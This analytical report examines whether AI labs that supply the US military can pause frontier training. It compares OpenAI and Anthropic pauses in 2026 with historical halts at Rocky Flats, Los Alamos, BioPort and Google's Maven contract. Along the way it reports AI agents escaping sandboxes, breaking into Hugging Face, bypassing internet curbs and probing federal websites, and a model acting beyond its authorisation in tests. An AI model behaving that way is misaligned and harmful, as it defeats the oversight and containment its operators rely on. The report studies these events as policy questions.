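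By the end of November Amodei was asking for legislation. In an essay, he proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. He also wanted "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the same essay he announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but the president has given no sign that he agrees.

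### Agencies with different interests

The government doesn't have a single view of what a lab should do. In May, a reporter asked Michael whether Anthropic could do anything to win back the Pentagon's favour, and he answered "not at the Department of War". Yet the Pentagon let the NSA keep access to Anthropic's models, and the Commerce Department's restrictions in June interrupted some of that access.

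The Philadelphia Inquirer describes similar inconsistency at the Treasury and the White House, where aides come and go and departments compete for larger roles. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August, members of Congress were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc".

These agencies would probably react differently to the same pause. A military command may hardly notice if the next model is late, but the NSA wants the newest hacking model as early as possible. The Commerce Department has been more concerned with who else can get that model. The White House has to weigh a lead over China against the chance of an accident that voters would blame on the president. A lab that withheld a hacking model from everyone, including the government, might please the Commerce Department and anger the NSA.

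The powers to punish or compel a lab are also divided, mainly between Hegseth and the Commerce Department. A general who objected to a pause would have to persuade one of them, or the president, to act. A lab could seek support from another department first, though that support might last no longer than the June restrictions did.

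## What happened when labs with defence customers paused in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work on safety grounds more than once in the second half of 2026. OpenAI did so while the military was using its models, so its pauses are the most direct test yet of the claim that a defence supplier can't pause development. Anthropic's pauses are a weaker test because the Pentagon was already removing the company's models.

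### What OpenAI was supplying

Late on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic from federal agencies, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company had agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). By September, troops using Maven had tried the newer versions of ChatGPT. Emil Michael said then that the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago", so OpenAI was probably supplying classified users throughout the pauses described here.

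OpenAI was also preparing a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. OpenAI said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the portal is used by 3 million civilian and military personnel, and that the people who defend the country should have "the best tools available". An official could cite that statement against OpenAI if a pause left troops with an old model.

The military version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August. Fortune (2026) reports that it handles sensitive but unclassified information, and that most military work involves information of this kind, much of it in routine paperwork for personnel, logistics and contracting. ChatGPT Mil keeps user data in its own environment, and OpenAI doesn't train on it. A logistics clerk could therefore keep using ChatGPT Mil whether or not OpenAI was training anything new.

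### The summer pause

OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI immediately halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked the other jobs one by one before letting them resume.

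It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. On 7 August it announced that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. From then on, many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

Smaller training runs, tests, other research and work on products for customers continued during the pause, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI hasn't mentioned any halt to the initial training of a base model, which comes before reinforcement learning.

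OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. If OpenAI had held it since late July, the pause lasted about five weeks. At Epoch's estimated rate of progress, the best models improve by about 1.3 points in five weeks, which is roughly the usual gap between the leading American labs. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

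OpenAI also delayed Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 3 September, just 27 days after the announcement. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work.

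The pause was expensive. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the lower figure is twice the $2 million listed as obligated in the public record of OpenAI's Pentagon award. That record may omit classified work, but if it is roughly complete, income from the award can hardly have influenced the decision to pause.

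The military got ChatGPT Mil about eight weeks later than Kelley and Konkel (2026) had reported in June in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. Early July had passed before OpenAI paused anything, so the pause didn't cause the original delay, though it may have lengthened it. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) mentions months of security testing before the launch but no pause.

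Pentagon officials added ChatGPT to the portal 13 days after OpenAI announced its pause, while some of the company's training was still on hold. They could easily have postponed the launch, so the timing also suggests that they did not see the pause as a sign of an unreliable supplier.

### Anthropic's halts that summer

Anthropic halted some of its work after its models broke into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Other training continued, and there is no report that customers lost access to Claude.

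By then, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its contracts and moved most of its classified work to other models. It therefore had little to lose from Anthropic's halts and few ways left to threaten the company.

The National Security Agency (NSA) was the exception, because it was still trying out Mythos. It kept access to that model during the halts. But given what had gone wrong, the paused environments probably included some that teach hacking skills, so the NSA may have had to wait a little longer for a successor. It did not complain publicly.

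### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again after an agent in a training run got round the company's restrictions on internet access on 20 September. It stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and tool use means letting the model do things such as search the web or execute code.

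In its announcement, OpenAI almost certainly meant inference for its own internal use. A defence customer who read it literally could have been alarmed, because soldiers who use ChatGPT are also running inference. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI added that its research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models. The danger was greatest in the research settings, because models still in development may not have finished their safety training.

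There is no report that ChatGPT Mil went down during those days, and a failure on a portal with 3 million potential users would have been hard to hide. An interruption on classified networks is even less likely, because a copy of the weights already running there doesn't depend on OpenAI's research computers.

It is less clear how much training stopped. The phrase "with tool-use" may apply to training as well as inference, and base models learn mostly by predicting text, without tools. OpenAI also mentioned only reinforcement learning in its statement about resuming. So the initial training of its next base model may have continued, although news reports described a pause in training its latest models.

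The length of the pause is also uncertain. OpenAI says training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. But on that day it seems to have stopped only the run in which the incident happened. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, dates the wider decision to Friday 25 September, which would mean most of the affected work stopped for only six days.

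OpenAI had set two conditions for resuming training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its internet restrictions and test the whole system further. It sent teams of agents to attack its own defences, and some of them escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and restarted training without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this restriction will last until better safeguards justify lifting it. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved in the incident.

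OpenAI itself judged that it had met the conditions. On 22 October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a review of weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A lab that decides for itself when to end a pause could end it early to please an important customer. Nothing suggests that a defence customer asked OpenAI to do so, and the company had a strong commercial reason to resume quickly.

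### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the plan because, in internal tests, the model sometimes did things it wasn't authorised to do.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but left its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in service. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs "more time" to meet its safety standards. That sounds more like a delay than a cancellation, so "shelved" may be too strong a word.

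It isn't publicly known whether any agency received GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. OpenAI would have had trouble justifying that, because vetting users doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models didn't prevent OpenAI from withholding it, because the 30 days begin at public release and there wasn't one.

The 30-day target did apply to GPT-6 Astra. The deadline was 3 October, and OpenAI's September pause overlapped with the 30 days. There is no public record of whether the military got the model in time. The pause need not have prevented it, because preparing a finished model for a government network is separate work from training a new one.

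### Did the Pentagon object?

There is no public sign that the Pentagon objected to any of these halts or asked for an exemption, or that OpenAI offered one. The statement announcing the September pause contains no exception for government work.

Michael praised OpenAI's newer models on 10 September, when he spoke to Vincent and other reporters about the military's AI suppliers. He also worried about depending on a lab that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", but his examples were Gemini or "some other model". OpenAI had admitted to delaying its frontier research only three weeks earlier, so it would have been an obvious example if Michael had thought the delay important.

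The White House knew about at least one of the delays. On 7 August an official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. The remark contains neither praise nor complaint. Still, officials could have objected before the model was ready, and there is no sign that they did.

On the day it announced the wider pause, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. Two civilian agencies commented on the agents' behaviour in September, but neither mentioned the pause. The Securities and Exchange Commission replied that the agents had accessed no non-public information, and the Department of Education had already said that it found no harm to its website or databases. President Trump spoke the next day about not "putting on brakes", but he was referring to the race with China and didn't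 tell OpenAI to resume.

This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of timing. OpenAI disclosed the two-week summer pause only after it ended. The September pause ended six days after the public heard of it, with a weekend in between, so an official who wanted to protest had three full working days before training resumed. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed the company was still paused.

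Secrecy also limits the evidence. OpenAI might have privately assured the Pentagon that its service to the military would continue, or agreed to keep refining its military models during the pause. The documents that would show this are classified or heavily redacted, as are any records of complaints from military officers. The public record can therefore establish that there was no open conflict, but it can't rule out private objections from the military.

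Some evidence also suggests that companies worried more about looking unsafe than about looking slow. On 5 August Tucker reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming after their models had escaped control. A company in that position may please its government customers by pausing, because a pause suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

### Pauses between October and December

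OpenAI has not announced another pause since it resumed training on 1 October, though it warned in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A run or a release that fails its review would have to wait, so short halts may become routine.

Anthropic has been more cautious. In October it disclosed that it had delayed a new base model by more than a month, and in November it announced a further delay of at least six weeks to its latest model and a pause in general releases. If the six weeks run from the announcement, the delay will last into January.

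Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic announced its November delay in advance and gave a minimum length, so officials have time to object. It is too early to know how they will react.

### Which kinds of pause these cases test

None of the halts in the table involved withdrawing a model, so they don't show whether a lab could withdraw one that soldiers or intelligence analysts already use.

| Halt | Kind of pause | Length | Lab's defence business at the time |
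|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Partial training pause | Two weeks | Classified users |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement-learning run | Partial training pause | Until 28 August, perhaps five weeks | Classified users |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Slower development and delayed release | 27 days from announcement to release | Classified users, then GenAI.mil as well |
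| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and external cyber tests | Partial training pause and halt to testing | Several weeks for the environments | Largely removed, except at the NSA |
| OpenAI: most capable models | Training pause, possibly partial, and halt to internal use | 6 to 11 days | Classified users and GenAI.mil |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Withholding | Since late September | Classified users and GenAI.mil |
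| Anthropic: latest model and new releases | Training pause and withholding from general release | At least six weeks for training | Excluded from Pentagon contracts |

OpenAI halted frontier training twice in about ten weeks, which shows that a lab with defence customers can pause. Between the two halts, the Pentagon opened ChatGPT to far more of its staff.

There is no evidence that the Pentagon put pressure on OpenAI, so the pauses don't show that the company could have resisted it. The simplest explanation for the lack of pressure is that the pauses did the military no noticeable harm. An analyst on Maven had the same model before, during and after each one. That counts against the second step of the argument, at least for pauses of a few weeks. The fourth step, about what the government could do to a lab that it wanted to keep going, remains untested.

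These pauses were also easy to accept because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and misbehaved on federal websites, and lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down. An official who objected would have been urging the company to keep running agents it had just failed to contain. A lab that paused because its researchers predicted a danger, without any incident as evidence, would probably get less sympathy.

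The military's access to other suppliers also helped. Google's Gemini had been on GenAI.mil since December 2025, and Grok arrived with ChatGPT, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. If OpenAI had fallen badly behind, the Pentagon could have moved users to either. Claude had no such competition on the classified networks in February, so a pause then would have been a harder test.

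If OpenAI paused for two weeks every quarter while its rivals kept working, it would lose eight weeks a year, or about 2 points on Epoch's index, which a defence customer could tolerate. A pause of six months or more would raise the problem Michael described, of troops left with a second-rate tool. No lab with defence customers has tried a pause that long.

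## What do earlier halts at defence suppliers show?

Some defence suppliers outside AI have stopped work for years at a time. In three of the four cases below, the military had no other American source for what it was missing.

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium pits, the cores that set off nuclear warheads. At the height of the Cold War, the plant made 1,000 to 2,000 pits a year, according to *Independent Assessment of the Two-Site Pit Production Decision* (Hunter, Hutton and colleagues, 2019). The Department of Energy owned the plant and paid a contractor to run it.

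In 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant over environmental violations. On 1 December that year Energy Secretary James Watkins announced that plutonium work there would stop indefinitely. Plutonium dust had built up in the ventilation ducts, and early reports suggested there was enough to start a nuclear reaction, though another study found less. Watkins admitted that the plant was critical to the country's defence and couldn't stay shut for long, but the Los Angeles Times' *Watkins Sets Up Strict Rules at Weapons Plant* (1989) quotes him as saying, "Production will not take precedence over safety." He thought work might resume in about six weeks.

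By March 1990 the Navy had enough warheads for only the first two of its new Trident submarines, with five more under construction. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told Congress that the country was close to being unable to continue the Trident programme. In public the Navy said only that plutonium was the Energy Department's responsibility and that it expected to meet its schedule. In private, Navy officials told reporters that further delay would have a serious effect (Los Angeles Times' *Trident Subs May Lack Warheads* (1990)). The Pentagon could have had similar worries during OpenAI's pauses without voicing them publicly.

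The administration was eager to reopen the plant. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that this was one of Watkins's top priorities, and *Bomb Plant Restart A Misguided Move*, a critical opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, said officials meant to run the plant for another 10 to 20 years. Watkins still accepted a federal safety board's recommendation that the plant pass a readiness review before restarting, as a letter from the U.S. Department of Energy (1990) confirms. In June 1992, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, said managers had found potentially significant safety problems that they should address before restarting.

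By then the government no longer needed the pits. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, it cancelled the W-88, the Trident warhead that was the plant's only remaining weapons project. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the United States had no warheads in production or on order for the first time in the nuclear age. So the government tolerated the halt for about two years while it still wanted the warhead. Nobody knows how long it would have waited if the Cold War had continued.

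After pit production stopped, the United States didn't make another plutonium pit fit for the stockpile until 2007, when Los Alamos produced 11, according to *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production Options for Congress* (Medalia, 2014). Until then, the country relied on the roughly 20,000 warheads it already had.

Stopping was also expensive. The sudden shutdown left large amounts of plutonium around the site, and *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003) says that guarding it and keeping it safe still took a sizeable workforce. A lab that halts a training run has only files and idle computers to look after.

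### Los Alamos

By 2013, PF-4, a building at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, was the only place in the country that could make plutonium pits or cut old ones open to see how they were ageing. If too much plutonium comes together, it can start a chain reaction and release a burst of radiation that kills people nearby. Criticality analysts calculate how much is safe at each workbench. Los Alamos estimated that it needed about 25 analysts and had two left, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility* (2016).

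Federal safety experts took this to Neile Miller, acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after nuclear weapons. She phoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended an immediate shutdown. McMillan was reluctant because he had thought he could fix the problems while work continued, but he ordered the halt within a day. This account comes mainly from Miller, in the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017). McMillan declined to be interviewed. A letter from the NNSA (2013) describes the halt as a precaution the director took in response to concerns that both sides shared.

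Officially, the head of the supplier decided to stop. But the government owned Los Alamos, which a private consortium ran on its behalf, and the official who phoned him represented the government.

All programme work with nuclear material stopped from 27 June. According to Davis and Verhaagen's (2013) report to the safety board, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 5, 2013*, staff could still move material if that was necessary to make it safe. McMillan assured employees that a pause of less than a year would have no significant effect on the laboratory's deliveries. The laboratory then restarted tasks one at a time, ranking them by importance to the mission and safety risk, and used smaller amounts of plutonium. According to the Center for Public Integrity, lower-risk tasks resumed first, and hazardous work began to resume only slowly during 2016. The last processes took longer, and in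 October 2017 managers stopped one group of them again after reviewers found that the safety analysis hadn't ruled out a chain reaction (Plaue, 2017, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending October 6, 2017*).

The laboratory missed 29 planned tests of old pits. The heads of the weapons laboratories relied on other kinds of test, mostly done elsewhere, when they assured the president each year that the warheads would work. Ernest Moniz, energy secretary for most of the halt, considered the gap "significant" but believed the existing pits would still function because they are so durable.

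The government did press for a restart. In 2014 Moniz and the NNSA's new head flew to Los Alamos to say that it was "a very high priority". Before their visit, the safety board had warned that McMillan was trying to restart high-risk work without first setting proper written standards. Moniz also told McMillan that he wasn't entirely satisfied with how some of McMillan's senior managers had reacted. So the same people were telling the laboratory both to hurry and to take more care.

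Pressure couldn't have produced the missing specialists in any case. An engineer needs 18 months of training to qualify as a criticality analyst and up to five years to become proficient. In early 2017, Los Alamos still had only 10 of the 27 analysts that the safety board said it needed for its work.

The years before the halt support the argument that dependence prevents a pause. Since 2006, Los Alamos had logged about 250 items on the quality of its criticality safety documents and how staff followed the rules. It kept working under interim limits while it slowly rewrote the documents. Experts the laboratory commissioned in 2013 traced nine weaknesses in its safety culture to a "production focus", and workers said deadlines were tied to bonuses. The demand for pits and tests may therefore have delayed the halt by years without anyone forbidding it. Demand wasn't the only reason for the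 delay, since the loss of specialists that made the situation so dangerous began only in 2011.

### BioPort

In 1998 the Pentagon began vaccinating all 2.4 million of its service members against anthrax, which it considered the greatest biological weapon threat to them. BioPort, in Michigan, was the only American manufacturer of the vaccine. Its plant had stopped production that January for renovation, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not let BioPort release vaccine from the renovated plant until the company met FDA manufacturing rules. In November 1999, inspectors listed 30 deficiencies.

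By April 2000 the Pentagon had about 273,000 usable vaccine doses and was giving 75,000 a month, according to *Medical Readiness* (Schuster, 2000), Senate testimony by an official at Congress's audit office. The initial course took six injections, so the stock would have covered about 45,000 new recipients, or 2 per cent of the force. The Pentagon rationed it by vaccinating only troops being sent to high-threat areas. It postponed vaccinating units that would be among the first to deploy in a crisis, which had been due to start that January. The defence secretary later announced a further slow-down, according to the record of a U.S. House hearing.

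The Pentagon seems to have pressed for speed but not for an exemption. Schuster thought its plan was optimistic in assuming that the FDA would quickly approve a revised way of testing old stock. In her testimony, she mentioned no request to use vaccine that the FDA hadn't released. The Pentagon may have made one privately, but it would have had a practical reason not to. Troops who refused the vaccine were disobeying an order, and ordering them to take an unapproved vaccine would have been much harder to defend.

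The Pentagon even made its own shortage worse by retesting vaccine that the FDA had already approved for purity, potency, sterility and safety. BioPort had 31 approved batches when production stopped, but only 11 had become available by April 2000. Some batches failed the new tests, and faults in the tests, such as the use of underweight guinea pigs, delayed others. A Pentagon contracting official also said the department intended to order BioPort to stop making vaccine and focus on proving that its process was reliable.

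The Defense Department raised BioPort's contract price and paid it $18.7 million in advance without interest, rather than punishing it, according to GAO's *Contract Management* (2000). A sole supplier in trouble can evidently get help from a customer that needs it to survive. But BioPort was trying to resume production, and the department might have treated a company that refused very differently.

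Salon's *The anthrax vaccine scandal* (2001) reported that in October 2001 BioPort was still the only maker of the vaccine and still lacked approval. The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper, later reported that approval looked close after nearly four years. It said about 500,000 people had received at least one injection, roughly a fifth of those the Pentagon had planned to protect.

### Google and Project Maven

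Project Maven, which later produced the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video automatically. Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of its employees protested, and executives told staff on 1 June 2018 that the company would not renew the contract. Google kept working until the contract ended in March 2019, and it did not rule out other military AI work, The Intercept (2018) reported.

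Google's employees objected to what the military would do with the software, much as Anthropic did in 2026, so this wasn't a safety pause. The company also let an agreement expire instead of breaking it.

Google's departure from Project Maven had little effect on the Pentagon. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a history of the project, reports that another company maintained Google's algorithms after Google left, so the military kept using them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its work on Maven, but the project continued. It had never depended much on the early software, whose detections were wrong more than half the time.

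Other companies were keen to join. Anduril, a defence start-up, had won a Maven contract in 2018, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019), and Microsoft and Amazon also took part. Toh and Mullins say that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, questions whether any one firm "took over", since public records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft did next. The Pentagon had replaced Google easily, but by the time of Poulson's article it had become dependent on Palantir, which it certified as the only company able to supply the Maven Smart System.

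One member of the Maven team blamed the delay caused by Google's resistance for a mistaken drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the American withdrawal. He argued that better software would have prevented it. Nobody can test that claim. Google had left the project more than two years before the strike, and the strike didn't involve Maven.

None of these accounts describes the government punishing Google. The company later won a small contract for software that processes aerial images, and in 2026 it signed a much larger AI deal with the Pentagon. Employees protested again, but their leverage now appeared limited, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

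### Who could say stop

| Case | Who decided | Other American suppliers | Length of halt | What the government did | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Flats | Energy secretary | None | Production never resumed | Prepared to reopen, then cancelled the warhead | Existing warheads |
| Los Alamos | Laboratory director, at a federal official's urging | None | More than four years for the last processes | Pressed for a restart but kept the safety reviews | Existing pits and other tests |
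| BioPort | FDA, by withholding approval | None | Nearly four years | Rationed doses and gave the company money | Vaccine made before the renovation |
| Google | The company, after staff protests | Several | Google did not return to the contract | Let the contract end | Google's old software, then other firms |

In the first three cases, the United States tolerated long halts in supplies that it considered vital and couldn't get elsewhere, which counts against the idea that dependence alone makes a halt impossible. But in each case, a regulator or the government owner had authority over safety. A general who wanted pits or vaccine had to argue with the energy secretary or the FDA, and couldn't accuse a private company of using the military's dependence as leverage.

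Only Google stopped on its own judgement, and the Pentagon could replace it. The most relevant case for a frontier lab would be a private supplier with no rival that chose to stop against the government's wishes, and none of the four fits that description. Anthropic came closest in February 2026, when Claude was the only AI model on the classified networks, but the company was offering to continue on its own terms.

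### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A pause in training would affect users much as a halt in production affects the owner of a stockpile. Warheads made in the 1980s still worked after Rocky Flats closed, and an existing AI model would still work if its maker stopped training the next one. The AI customer would be better off than the vaccine programme was in one respect, because answering questions doesn't use up a model the way injections use up doses.

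The larger difference is how quickly the product becomes outdated. A plutonium pit loses little of its value in a decade, and no competitor was releasing a better anthrax vaccine every few months. A frozen model falls behind its rivals by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. The military could wait years for pits, but it would have good reason to complain about having to wait that long for a new model.

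The Trident submarines also show how a halt in future production can hurt. The Navy kept everything it already had, but it was building submarines around warheads that the plant had not yet made. A training pause would do the same kind of damage if the Pentagon designed a drone fleet around a model that a lab had promised for next year. Agencies that buy systems only for models that already exist would avoid this damage.

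No American regulator has power over AI labs comparable to the FDA's authority over vaccines. The government has interrupted releases, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, but no agency licenses training or decides when it is safe to resume. A lab that paused would have no official finding to show the Pentagon, which might dismiss its reasons as excessive caution or politics.

A regulator would give a lab that protection but would probably also make pauses longer. Watkins expected the halt at Rocky Flats to last six weeks, and McMillan spoke of less than a year at Los Alamos. Both halts lasted far longer, partly because reviewers kept finding more to fix. OpenAI judged its own repairs in September 2026 and resumed training within days. Defence officials may find short, self-declared pauses easier to accept, but outsiders have the least reason to trust them.

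These four cases can't show how often dependence prevents halts, because they were chosen as cases where a supplier did stop. If a supplier considered stopping but carried on because the military needed its product, there may be no announcement or official inquiry to find. The years of continued work at Los Alamos before 2013 may have been partly such a case, and investigators examined them closely only after the laboratory had stopped.
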